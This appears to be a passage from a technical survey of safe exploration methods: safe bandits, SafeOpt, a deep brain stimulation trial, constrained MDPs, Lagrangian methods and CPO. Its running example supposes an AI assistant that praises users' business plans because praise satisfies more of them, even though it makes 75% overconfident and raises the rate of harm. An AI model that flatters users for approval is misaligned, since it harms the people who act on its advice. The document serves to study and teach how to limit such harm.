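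If the operator knows that the starting action is safe but doesn't know its exact cost, the learner can first repeat that action until it has estimated the slack. This takes a long time if the slack is small.

### Two earlier algorithms

In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) address the problem of the best action being missing from the safe set by exploring first. Their learner starts by taking random actions from a small region that is safe under any plausible weights. After this initial period, it chooses optimistically within the safe set, which it updates each round. In one of their simulations, skipping the initial period led to much higher regret.

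The length of that period depends on the slack of the best safe action, whereas Pacchiano and colleagues' bound depends on the slack of the starting action. If the best action is well within the limit, a moderately accurate estimate is enough to certify it as safe. The initial period then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T, and total regret grows roughly as √T. If the best action lies exactly on the limit, no finite amount of data will certify it. The learner then needs a much longer initial period, and regret grows roughly as T to the power 2/3.

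The best action often lies on the safety limit. In the dosing example, benefit and harm both rise with the dose, so the best dose is 0.80, which leaves no slack. The faster rate also requires the learner to know the best action's slack in advance. Amani and colleagues propose a version that estimates this slack during exploration and stops exploring once it has done enough. It did better in a simulation, but they do not separately prove a bound on its regret.

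Khezeli and Bitar, whose constraint is a floor on each arm's expected reward, have their learner explore by blending a safe arm with a random one:

$$x_t = (1-\rho)\,x_{\text{safe}} + \rho\,x_{\text{random}}.$$

In their simulation, the arms form a disc of radius 1, and the expected rewards of any two arms differ by at most 2. The baseline earns 2.24 and the floor is 80% of that, or 1.79, which leaves a slack of 0.448. The learner can therefore blend the baseline with the random arm, giving the random arm a weight of 0.448/2, or 22.4%, before it has any data. As data arrive, it replaces the baseline in this blend with the arm that has the highest lower bound, once that bound reaches the baseline's reward. It plays the arm that looks best whenever that arm's lower bound is above the floor and it has explored enough in every direction.

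The method stayed above the floor in all 250 simulated runs. Kazerouni and colleagues' conservative algorithm, which limits only the cumulative loss, fell below the floor early on. Its regret grew more slowly at first because its constraint is looser. The test was fairly easy, since the best arm earns 2.40, only 7% more than the baseline.

Khezeli and Bitar's learner also has a generally easier task because its constraint is a floor on reward. The best arm is therefore also the safest, and learning about reward is the same as learning about safety. This isn't true of a drug that works better at more toxic doses, since no dose is both the most effective and the safest.

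| Method | What it limits | What it needs at the start | Growth of regret, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | A linear function of the weights that determine the loss | A bound on the size of the weights | √T if the best action's slack is positive and known, otherwise T^(2/3) |
| Khezeli and Bitar | Expected reward, from below | A baseline whose reward is above the floor | √T |
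| Pacchiano and colleagues | A separate cost that the learner observes | A safe action with slack | √T, multiplied by a factor that rises as slack falls |

Pacchiano and colleagues' better rate does not directly apply to the problem Amani and colleagues study, where the learner observes the loss but never the value of the constraint.

#### When actions do not blend

Exploring in small steps works only if two actions can be blended into a third. A clinic can give 60% of a dose, but an assistant cannot blend two replies. It can instead choose between them at random, so Pacchiano and colleagues also analyse a looser constraint that limits the average cost of the random choice in each round.

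This version works even for arms that have nothing in common. The learner can send each request to an untested variant with a probability of 0.5%, much as the assistant's operator could send it 500 of a day's 100,000 requests, and keep the average cost of every round within the limit. But a user who gets the variant has no protection, so this version no longer guarantees that every action is safe.

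### SafeOpt: learning a smooth curve

Many systems are not linear. A robot controller, for example, may work well at a moderate setting and badly on either side of it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm for such cases. It looks for the decision x with the highest performance f(x), and every decision it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ τ, so τ is a minimum here.

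SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown curve as random and assumes that similar decisions have similar results. A function k(x, x′), called the kernel, sets how closely the results at two points should agree. After observing results y at several points, the model predicts the following mean and variance at any point x:

$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x.$$

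K contains the kernel values between all pairs of observed points, k_x contains those between x and each observed point, and σ² is the noise variance. Suppose the only observation is a result of 1 at point 0, the noise variance is 0.1, and the kernel is the bell-shaped curve exp(−distance²/2). At a distance of 0.5, the model predicts 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.54. At a distance of 2, it predicts 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.99, which is almost the same as its prediction with no data.

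The lower bound ℓ(x) and upper bound u(x) lie a fixed number of standard deviations below and above the mean. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so the interval at a point never widens.

#### The safe set

SafeOpt assumes that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. If a safe point x has a lower bound well above the floor, the points around it must be safe too. The new safe set contains every x′ for which some x in the old safe set satisfies

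$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge \tau,$$

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two. If the lower bound at x is 0.3 above the floor and L is 1, all points within 0.3 of x are safe. If L is 2, only those within 0.15 are.

#### Choosing the next point

SafeOpt considers two kinds of point within the safe set. A possible maximiser is a point whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set, so it could still be the best. A possible expander is a point that would allow SafeOpt to certify a new point outside the set as safe if its true value equalled its upper bound. SafeOpt then tries the possible maximiser or expander with the widest interval.

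Suppose a machine has five settings, 4.5, 4.7, 5.0, 5.3 and 5.6, the floor is 0, and L is 1. The machine started at 5.0, which now has a lower bound of 0.30. This certifies 4.7 and 5.3, but not 4.5 or 5.6.

| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Possible maximiser | Possible expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No | Yes, to 4.5 |
| 5.0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Yes | No |
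| 5.3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes, to 5.6 |

SafeOpt tries 5.3 next. If repeated measurements raise its lower bound to 0.30 or more, setting 5.6 becomes safe.

Setting 4.7 cannot be the best of the three, but SafeOpt will still try it later, because a better setting may lie beyond it. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method, Safe-UCB, which always tries the safe point with the highest upper bound. Over 100 random functions with 100 starting points each, SafeOpt had lower average regret. Safe-UCB sometimes did not try poor points at the edge of its safe set and got stuck at a local maximum.

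#### What the theorem promises

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe point and, after enough rounds, finds a point within ε of the best one it can safely reach. The number of rounds needed grows with the size of the reachable region and roughly in proportion to 1/ε².

The proof uses very wide intervals. Their width depends partly on a term that measures how much one could learn about the curve from the data. Even if that term is only 1, after 100 rounds with δ at 5%, the interval extends about 360 standard deviations on each side of the mean. The safe set would grow extremely slowly with such wide intervals, but the theorem no longer guarantees safety if an engineer uses narrower ones.

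Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on a dataset of 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. In both tests, an algorithm without a safety rule soon chose items below the safety floor. SafeOpt did so very rarely on the film ratings. On the rat data, it explored a large part of the reachable set. These tests used recorded data, so no animal received a stimulation that SafeOpt had chosen.

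#### Separate safety limits

The original algorithm uses one quantity for both performance and safety, as Khezeli and Bitar do. In *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021) separate them because the two often conflict, as when a robot's shortest path passes close to an obstacle. Their version models performance and each safety measure with its own curve, and tries only settings that are safe on every measure. They applied it to the controller of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) had already adapted SafeOpt to quadrotors, using only the Gaussian process's intervals, and not L, to certify settings as safe.

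### Safe regions out of reach

SafeOpt may never find the best safe setting. Suppose a machine's settings run from 0 to 10, and performance is above the floor between 3 and 6 and between 8 and 10. The best setting is 9, but the operator knows only that 5 is safe. Performance drops to the floor at 6, so as SafeOpt's safe set grows towards 6, the distance it can certify around each new point shrinks towards zero.

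More data would not let SafeOpt certify setting 8 from the first region. If L is correct, the range certified around a safe point never includes an unsafe point. The unsafe settings in between are closer to every point in the first region than setting 8 is, so any range that reached setting 8 would include them too. With several adjustable settings, SafeOpt can sometimes go around an unsafe area, but it cannot cross one that completely separates two safe regions.

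A narrow passage can stop SafeOpt even if every point in it is safe. To define what a learner can reach when it knows f only to within ε, Sui and colleagues start from a set S and add every x′ for which some x in S satisfies

$$f(x) - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge \tau.$$

This step repeats until it adds no new settings. If settings are 0.1 apart, L is 1 and ε is 0.05, the learner can step from one setting to the next only if performance at the current setting is at least 0.15 above the floor. A stretch of settings at 0.10 above the floor is safe, but the learner cannot cross it.

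The best point in the reachable set is therefore the standard target for methods of this type. In Sui and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm without safety limits beat that target by crossing unsafe areas to find higher peaks. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) drops L and uses only the Gaussian process to certify points, but it has the same target.

In a linear problem where the learner can blend actions, the safe actions form one connected region. The constraint value of a blend lies between those of the two actions, so every blend of a safe starting action and the best safe action is also safe. Linear methods can therefore move through these blends toward the best safe action, whereas SafeOpt may not reach it if it lies in a separate safe region.

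An operator who knows a safe setting in each region can give SafeOpt several starting points. *BOATS* (2024), which uses SafeOpt to control heat-driven sound oscillations, warns that the algorithm may have trouble when some safe regions contain no starting point. To find an unknown safe region, the operator needs evidence from another source, such as a simulation, or must accept the risk of an unsafe trial.

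### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, an implanted device sends electrical pulses into the brain, which can reduce tremor. Clinicians usually find the right settings by trial and error, and too much current causes side effects such as tingling or muscle contractions. In *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022) tested an automated search for these settings in 15 patients, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor.

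At each setting, the patient did two standard movement tasks while a smartwatch measured the tremor, then rated any side effects. The algorithm combined tremor and side effects into one score and used a Gaussian process to model how the score varied with the current and the choice of electrode contacts. Lower scores were better. Tremor was on a scale from 0 to 4, and a mild side effect added 1 to the score while a moderate one added 4. Since tremor could fall by at most 4 points, no improvement could outweigh a moderate side effect, but a drop of more than 1 point could outweigh a mild one.

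In the first phase, a clinician set the maximum amplitude for each group of contacts. In the second, the maximum was 5 volts for every group, and a safe search algorithm had to find the tolerable range itself.

| Phase | Who set the safe range | Settings tested before the search settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinician | 15.1 ± 0.7 |
| 2 | Algorithm, up to 5 volts | 17.7 ± 4.9 |

Finding the safe range automatically took only two or three more settings on average, although the number varied more. Tremor at the best automated settings was statistically comparable to that at the patients' usual clinical settings. With 15 patients, this does not rule out a meaningful difference. The patients and examiners also knew during the final comparison which settings were active.

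The trial also had safeguards besides the algorithm. The researchers kept the 5-volt cap, checked each new setting before applying it, and could switch the stimulation off quickly. All the patients had lived with their implants for at least six months and already had working settings. The results support using a safe search alongside other safeguards, but the trial did not test the search without them.

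Small effects make this kind of search harder. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* reports simulations in which standard search methods, without a safety rule, did poorly when the treatment had a small effect. They spent too many trials at the edges of the range, where their estimates were most uncertain. SafeOpt also tends to try points at the edge of its safe set, because it needs them to expand the set, so a weak or noisy signal could cause it to run many trials close to the safety limit.

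### Starting without a known safe action

Without data or prior knowledge, the learner's first choice is a guess, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that engineers can often use simulation or their knowledge of the system to find a setting that is safe but performs poorly. That setting must also leave some slack for exploration.

Some recent work requires weaker prior knowledge than a known safe action. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's 2026 dosing model, which limits the cost each patient actually experiences, the operator does not have to supply a safe dose. Cost is proportional to the dose, so a zero dose is always safe, but the learner gains no information from it. The learner therefore calculates a safe starting dose above zero from an upper limit on the mean cost of a full dose. This limit follows from assumed limits on the patient's measurements and the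 model's weights.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8, a full dose has a mean cost of at most 1.5, and the allowance for noise at a 1% failure probability is 0.61, as in the earlier example. The first patient can then receive up to 0.8/(1.5 + 0.61), or 38%, of a full dose. The algorithm then raises the dose as data arrive, using the optimistic-pessimistic rule, and its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

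This moves the need for prior knowledge into the model, because the operator must know how cost scales with the dose and have a valid upper bound on the cost of a full dose. Amani and colleagues calculated their starting region similarly in 2019, for limits on expected cost. A zero dose is safe only in that it has no toxic effects, since withholding treatment can seriously harm a patient with a dangerous infection.

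SHPRR, the 2026 method for a baseline that is no longer available, replaces the safe action with a starting budget for early losses. This works if the operator can tolerate some poor results at first, but it does not make each action safe. A hospital choosing between two surgical procedures has no equivalent of a zero dose and cannot accept early losses, so it would still need to know that one procedure is safe before a learner could begin.

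## Constrained Markov decision processes: limits over sequences of actions

Safe-set methods assume that an action's harm appears in the round in which the learner takes it. Some actions do harm only later, as when daily doses of a drug build up in the body. A constrained Markov decision process accounts for this by limiting the expected cost of the whole sequence of actions.

Suppose a user shows the assistant a business plan. In the first turn, the assistant can praise the plan or question it. In the second turn, it answers a practical question about the plan, and the user acts on the answer. Praise makes 75% of users overconfident. Acting on the answer harms 5% of overconfident users, who tend to ignore the warnings in it, and 1% of the others.

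| First action | Users satisfied | Harm in the first turn | Users made overconfident | Harm in the second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 80% | 0% | 75% | 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 1% = 4% |
| Question | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

A bandit learner that treated each turn as a separate round would always choose praise, because praise satisfies more users and has no cost in its own round. The harm would appear to come from the second answer, which is the same in both cases.

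### The definition

The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, apply its framework to a learner that does not know the process in advance. An episode has H steps. At step h, the learner is in state s and takes action a, which brings a reward r_h(s,a) and a cost c_h(s,a), both between 0 and 1. It then moves to state s′ with probability P_h(s′|s,a). The aim is to find the policy π that solves

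$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \tau, \qquad V_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_h,a_h)\right],$$

where V_r(π) is the expected total reward, defined in the same way as V_c(π). In the example, H is 2, the two states are "overconfident" and "not overconfident", and τ is 1.5%.

If the assistant must treat every user alike, it has to question every plan, which satisfies 50% of users. If it can instead praise one plan in six at random, the harm rate is 1% + 3%/6 = 1.5%, exactly the limit, and it satisfies 55% of users.

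An ordinary Markov decision process never requires such randomness, because one can solve it backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state. This method fails when the total cost is limited, because whether the assistant can praise one user without exceeding the limit depends on how often it praises the others. With randomness, the limit also protects users only on average, since those who receive praise face a 4% risk.

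### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

Searching over policies directly is awkward because the chance of reaching a state depends on the product of many earlier choices. Efroni and colleagues instead describe a policy by its occupancy measure q_h(s,a), the probability that the learner is in state s at step h and takes action a. Expected reward and cost are then simple weighted sums, and the best policy solves a linear programme:

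$$\max_q \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a) \le \tau,$$

$$\sum_{x,b} q_{h-1}(x,b)\,P_{h-1}(s|x,b) = \sum_a q_h(s,a) \quad \text{for } h \ge 2, \qquad q_h(s,a) \ge 0.$$

The second line requires the probability of arriving in state s, from any state x and action b at the previous step, to equal the probability of being there. At the first step, the probabilities must match the known starting distribution. The solution gives the policy through

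$$\pi_h(a|s) = \frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_b q_h(s,b)}.$$

If the assistant praises a share p of plans, the probability of "overconfident" in the second turn is 0.75p. The expected cost is 0.05 × 0.75p + 0.01 × (1 − 0.75p), or 0.01 + 0.03p, and the expected reward is 0.5 + 0.3p. Both rise with p, and the cost reaches 0.015 at p = 1/6.

Software solves linear programmes reliably, but their size grows quickly with the number of states, actions and steps. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, this one has 20,000 variables. The version that Efroni and colleagues use when the learner must also search over plausible transition probabilities has 2 million.

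### A price on harm

The Lagrangian method avoids the large programme by putting a price λ on cost. For a fixed price, the learner maximises

$$V_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(V_c(\pi) - \tau\right),$$

which is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc, so it can work backwards from the last step. After each episode, it adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(V_c(\pi_k) - \tau)\}.$$

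Here π_k is the policy in episode k, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The Lagrange multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it. The primal-dual algorithms mentioned earlier update the policy and the multiplier together in small steps.

In the example, praise satisfies an extra 30 users per 100 and harms an extra three, so the right penalty for each harmed user is 10 satisfied users. If the penalty is lower, the best policy always praises, and if it is higher, the best policy always questions. The mixture of one in six is among the best policies only when the penalty is exactly 10, and even then the method does not favor it over the other two.

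Suppose the operator updates the Lagrange multiplier once a day, with η = 40. A day of praise raises it by 40 × (0.04 − 0.015) = 1, and a day of questions lowers it by 40 × (0.015 − 0.01) = 0.2.

| Day | Price | Policy | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | Praise everyone | 4% |
| 2 | 10.9 | Question everyone | 1% |
| 3 | 10.7 | Question everyone | 1% |
| 4 | 10.5 | Question everyone | 1% |
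| 5 | 10.3 | Question everyone | 1% |
| 6 | 10.1 | Question everyone | 1% |
| 7 | 9.9 | Praise everyone | 4% |

The average over each six-day cycle is exactly 1.5%, but one day in six has a harm rate of 4%, and this continues forever.

#### Why the errors cancel

Adding up the price updates shows why proofs about this method usually concern the average. Over K episodes,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_c(\pi_k)-\tau\right) \le \frac{\lambda_{K+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta}.$$

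The Lagrange multiplier tracks the running total of violations minus slack, so a bound on the multiplier also bounds that total. In the example, the multiplier starts at zero and never exceeds 11. At 100,000 conversations a day, this limits the net excess to at most 27,500 harmful conversations, however long the system runs. But if slack doesn't offset violations, the 600 days after the cycle begins add 250,000 harmful conversations to the excess.

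Efroni and colleagues prove the stronger kind of bound, which counts only the excesses, for their linear-programming algorithms, but could bound only the net total for their Lagrangian algorithms. Müller and colleagues later showed that the difference matters in practice. On a randomly generated process with five states, five actions and five steps, the standard primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the limit for as long as they ran it. A larger step size made it oscillate faster, but changing the step size did not make the oscillations smaller.

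Their remedy is to add a small bonus for random policies and to shrink the price slightly at each update. The bonus makes the policy change gradually with the price instead of jumping from one extreme to the other. In the business-plan example, a bonus with a weight of 0.1 lets the price settle at about 15, where the assistant praises one plan in six every day. (This leaves out the shrinking of the price.)

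Müller and colleagues prove that the total excess then grows no faster than K^0.93, leaving out constants and logarithms. Over a million episodes, that is 380,000 units, compared with 1,000 for a square-root bound. Their simulations did much better, but the researchers chose the settings by trial. With the settings from the theorem, the benefit took many episodes to appear.

Two newer papers develop this approach. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) adds a safety margin that shrinks over time, which keeps the total excess over the limits nearly constant. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the reward lost by a single policy in terms of how far its Lagrange multiplier is from the optimal one, so the guarantee does not require averaging policies.

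### Optimistic and pessimistic learning

A learner that does not know the harm rates or transition probabilities has to estimate them, and it can handle the uncertainty optimistically or pessimistically. Efroni and colleagues use optimism for both reward and cost. Their learner assumes the lowest plausible costs so that it doesn't rule out the best policy by mistake. A pessimistic learner assumes the highest plausible costs, which amounts to tightening the threshold by the estimation error.

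Suppose the assistant's operator knows that questioning leads to harm 1% of the time, and estimates the rate for praise at 4%, give or take 1 percentage point.

| Learner | Assumed harm rate after praise | Plans it praises | True overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 3% | 25% | 1.75% |
| Fully informed | 4% | 16.7% | 1.5% |
| Pessimistic | 5% | 12.5% | 1.375% |

The optimistic learner breaks the limit but collects twice as much data on praise, so its error shrinks sooner. In Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming algorithms, the total excess over the limit and the regret both grow roughly as the square root of the number of episodes.

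#### Starting from a known safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, remove these violations by applying the optimistic-pessimistic rule from constrained bandits to whole policies. Their learner knows a baseline policy whose expected cost c₀ is below τ. It proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all past episodes.
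2. It adds a margin to each estimated cost and computes the baseline's pessimistic total cost.
3. If that total is at least (τ + c₀)/2, halfway between the baseline's true cost and the limit, it runs the baseline for another episode.
4. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most τ and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

At first, the learner's model is too uncertain to confirm even that the baseline is safe, so step 3 is necessary. Once the model can confirm this, the learner can give untried actions a small probability. If nothing were known about praise, the assistant would have to assume that it harms everyone. It could still praise about 0.5% of plans, because the rate of harm would be 1% + 0.5% × 99%, just below 1.5%.

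With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy this learner runs keeps its expected cost within the limit. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes and scales inversely with the slack τ − c₀, as in the bandit version.

The margins are far larger than in a bandit, because an error in the transition probabilities can affect every later step. For an action that the learner has taken N times in a given state and step, the pessimistic cost is

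$$\hat c_h(s,a) + (1 + HS)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}},$$

where S is the number of states and Z a logarithmic term. With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps, ten million episodes and δ at 5%, the margin after a million trials of one action is still about 12, although the cost of a step can never exceed 1.

#### Less time on the baseline

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented this algorithm and found that it ran the baseline for very long periods. Their method adds a second kind of optimism by choosing, along with the policy, the most favourable transition probabilities that are consistent with the data. The cost margin is large enough to cover the difference between those probabilities and the true ones, so the policy remains safe. The method lowers the regret bound by a factor of √S, which is 10 for 100 states.

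It also begins with the baseline, for a number of episodes that grows roughly as

$$\frac{S^2AH^4}{(\tau-c_0)^2},$$

where A is the number of actions. Halving the slack therefore makes this first phase four times as long.

Bura and colleagues compared the methods on small simulated problems. In one, a wireless station sends video to a device that can store up to 20 packets. At each of 10 steps, the station chooses between a fast and a slow service. It tries to keep the device from running out of packets while using the fast service for at most five steps on average. The baseline used only a fifth of that limit. Over 20 runs, Efroni and colleagues' optimistic algorithm learned fastest but broke the limit significantly. The two pessimistic methods never broke it, and the new one stopped using the baseline much sooner. A less cautious baseline reduced regret slightly.

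These methods keep separate counts for every state, action and step. That is possible with 21 storage levels, but not with all the texts a conversation could contain, so larger systems replace the counts with neural networks. The proofs also assume that the costs and transition probabilities do not change between episodes.

#### Without a known safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues offer a second algorithm for learners without a known safe policy. It requires only c₀, the expected harm of some policy. The algorithm penalizes harm, using a limit that starts tighter than τ and gradually loosens.

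The bound on total violation does not depend on the number of episodes, but this is again a net total. The algorithm breaks the limit in early episodes, and the proof offsets those violations with the safety margin in later ones.

### How many episodes learning takes

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes a learner needs before it can return a good policy. Let ε be the accepted error, so that the returned policy's expected total reward is at most ε below that of the best permitted policy. If its expected cost may also exceed the limit by up to ε, the number of episodes is of order

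$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This matches the known minimum for learning without any safety limit, apart from constants and logarithms. If the returned policy must not exceed the limit at all, the number is of order

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}, \qquad \zeta = \max_\pi\left(\tau - V_c(\pi)\right).$$

The slack ζ is the difference between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy, which may not be the baseline. The table uses 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps, a maximum total reward of 20 and an ε of 1.

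| Requirement for the returned policy | Slack ζ | Order of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at most τ + ε | Any | 8 million |
| Cost at most τ | 0.5 | 12.8 billion |
| Cost at most τ | 0.1 | 320 billion |

Cutting the slack from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the number of episodes by 25. To be sure of meeting the limit despite estimation error, the algorithm has to aim below it by a margin Δ. One way to lower the best policy's cost by Δ is to replace it with the safest policy in a share Δ/ζ of episodes. This loses at most HΔ/ζ in reward, so to keep the loss to ε/2, Δ can be at most ζε/(2H). A smaller slack therefore means a smaller margin, and the data needed to estimate costs to within that margin grow as 1/Δ². Liu, Li and Yang show that this dependence on slack is unavoidable, because a known lower bound has the same form even for a learner that can test any action in any state.

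#### The returned policy and the policies tried

Both figures apply only to the policy the algorithm returns, so the policies it tries while learning may be unsafe. During learning, it uses optimistic cost estimates and a penalty for harm, and safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones in its violation bound.

The returned policy is a random mixture of the policies from all episodes, so its expected cost is their average. In the business-plan example, a mixture of the six policies in one cycle has a harm rate of exactly 1.5% and would count as no violation, although one of the six has a rate of 4%.

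If the operator draws one of the mixture's six policies at random for each conversation, the daily harm rate will be close to 1.5%. An operator who instead draws once and uses that policy for everyone has a one-in-six chance of releasing the policy with a 4% harm rate.

### Several objectives

Many systems have more than one goal, such as speed and low energy use for a robot. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) study how to learn a policy that suits a given preference among the goals while staying within safety limits. They look for policies that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. Finding all such policies first and then removing the unsafe ones does not work, because the best safe policy may be worse on every goal than some unsafe policy and so be excluded from the start.

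Their method needs a known policy with slack on every limit. Before each episode, it computes a new candidate policy and the candidate's pessimistic cost U. If U is above τ, it runs the known safe policy instead with probability

$$\psi = \frac{U-\tau}{U-c_0}.$$

With several limits, the assistant runs the safe policy with the highest probability that any of them requires. For a candidate that always praises, U is 5%, c₀ is 1% and τ is 1.5%, so the assistant runs the safe policy 87.5% of the time, which makes the average pessimistic cost exactly 1.5%.

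Li, Shu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy they run during learning violates a limit. A "policy" here includes the random choice at the start of the episode. If that choice selects the candidate, the whole episode follows it, and the candidate's own expected cost may exceed the limit. The final policy doesn't need this initial choice, because the method averages the occupancy measures of all the policies it ran and converts the result into a single policy that makes its random choices step by step.

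If the operator knows a safe policy but not its cost, the learner first repeats that policy, without violating any limit, until it has estimated the slack. If the operator knows only that some safe policy exists, the learner has to find one and may violate limits during this estimation phase. One algorithm looks for policies with lower costs while another puts more weight on the limits those policies break. The phase ends once the data show enough slack on every limit, and a mixture of the policies tried so far serves as the safe policy.

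From then on, every policy is safe with high probability. The total excess, without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones, is at most the length of the estimation phase times the highest possible cost of an episode. This bound does not depend on how long the system runs afterwards, but it can be enormous. With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and a slack of 0.5, the formula gives a phase of about 64 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A cautious baseline removes the need for this phase, even if the baseline performs poorly. For a self-driving car, Li, Shu and colleagues suggest a rule-based controller that prioritizes avoiding collisions and obeys strict speed limits.

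## Neural safe reinforcement learning and runtime shields

A robot with dozens of sensors, or an assistant that may receive any text, has too many possible states to keep a separate estimate for each in a table, so it uses neural networks. One network, the policy, turns a state into a probability for each action. Often a second network, called a critic, predicts future cost or reward.

Neural networks can choose sensible actions in states that were not in their training data, but their outputs don't indicate how much data supports a prediction. In a table, the number of times an action has been tried determines the width of the confidence bound on its cost. A network outputs a number for every state, whether or not it was trained on anything similar, and an update that corrects its behaviour in one state can change its behaviour in others. Theorems about neural methods either contain quantities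 that nobody can compute, such as a maximum over all states, or assume exact calculations where the software uses samples. Researchers therefore mostly judge safety by running the policy, usually in a simulator, and measuring the cost.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

An early attempt to keep neural policies within a limit throughout training came from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, CPO, improves the policy in small steps and predicts the cost of each new policy from episodes recorded under the current one, π_k. Let A_c(s,a) be the cost advantage, the extra future cost of taking action a in state s instead of following π_k, and let A_r(s,a) be the same for reward. CPO looks for the policy π that solves

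$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}[A_r(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}[A_c(s,a)] \le \tau, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_k)\le D.$$

The discount γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and D limits that difference.

The prediction uses the new policy's actions but the old policy's states, so it can be wrong. Suppose a robot passes a ledge in 1% of episodes and falls off in 10% of those, so it falls in 0.1% of all episodes. A new policy takes a shorter route that passes the ledge in 10% of episodes, and it moves faster, so it falls in half of those. The prediction calculates the effect of each change separately and adds both to the old rate. The extra visits at the old risk add 9% × 10%, or 0.9 percentage points, and the extra risk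 at the old number of visits adds 1% × 40%, or 0.4 points. The predicted rate is 1.4%, within a limit of 1.5%, but the true rate is 10% × 50%, or 5%.

The missing 3.6 points are the product of the two changes. If each change were a tenth as large, the product would be a hundredth as large, which is why CPO limits the size of its steps. Achiam and colleagues prove that a step can exceed the limit by at most

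$$\frac{\sqrt{2D}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε_c is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With γ at 0.99, D at 0.01 and ε_c at 0.1, this is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so here the theorem guarantees nothing.

The working version also approximates cost as a linear function of the network's weights near their current values and estimates the slope from samples. If the policy is over the limit and no permitted step would bring it back within the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that lowers cost and ignores reward. Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by including in the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

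In simulations, constrained policy optimization (CPO) kept the cost close to the limit. Fixed penalties were much harder to set. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, a four-legged robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### Lagrangian methods and overshoot

Neural versions of the Lagrangian method adjust the penalty on cost automatically. PPO-Lagrangian builds on PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural policies in small steps. It replaces PPO's reward advantage A_r with A_r − λA_c, where A_c is the cost advantage and λ is the penalty weight. It raises λ when recent episodes exceeded the cost limit and lowers it when they did not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this takes little extra code.

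It also worked better than CPO on OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. This contradicted an earlier result. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration.

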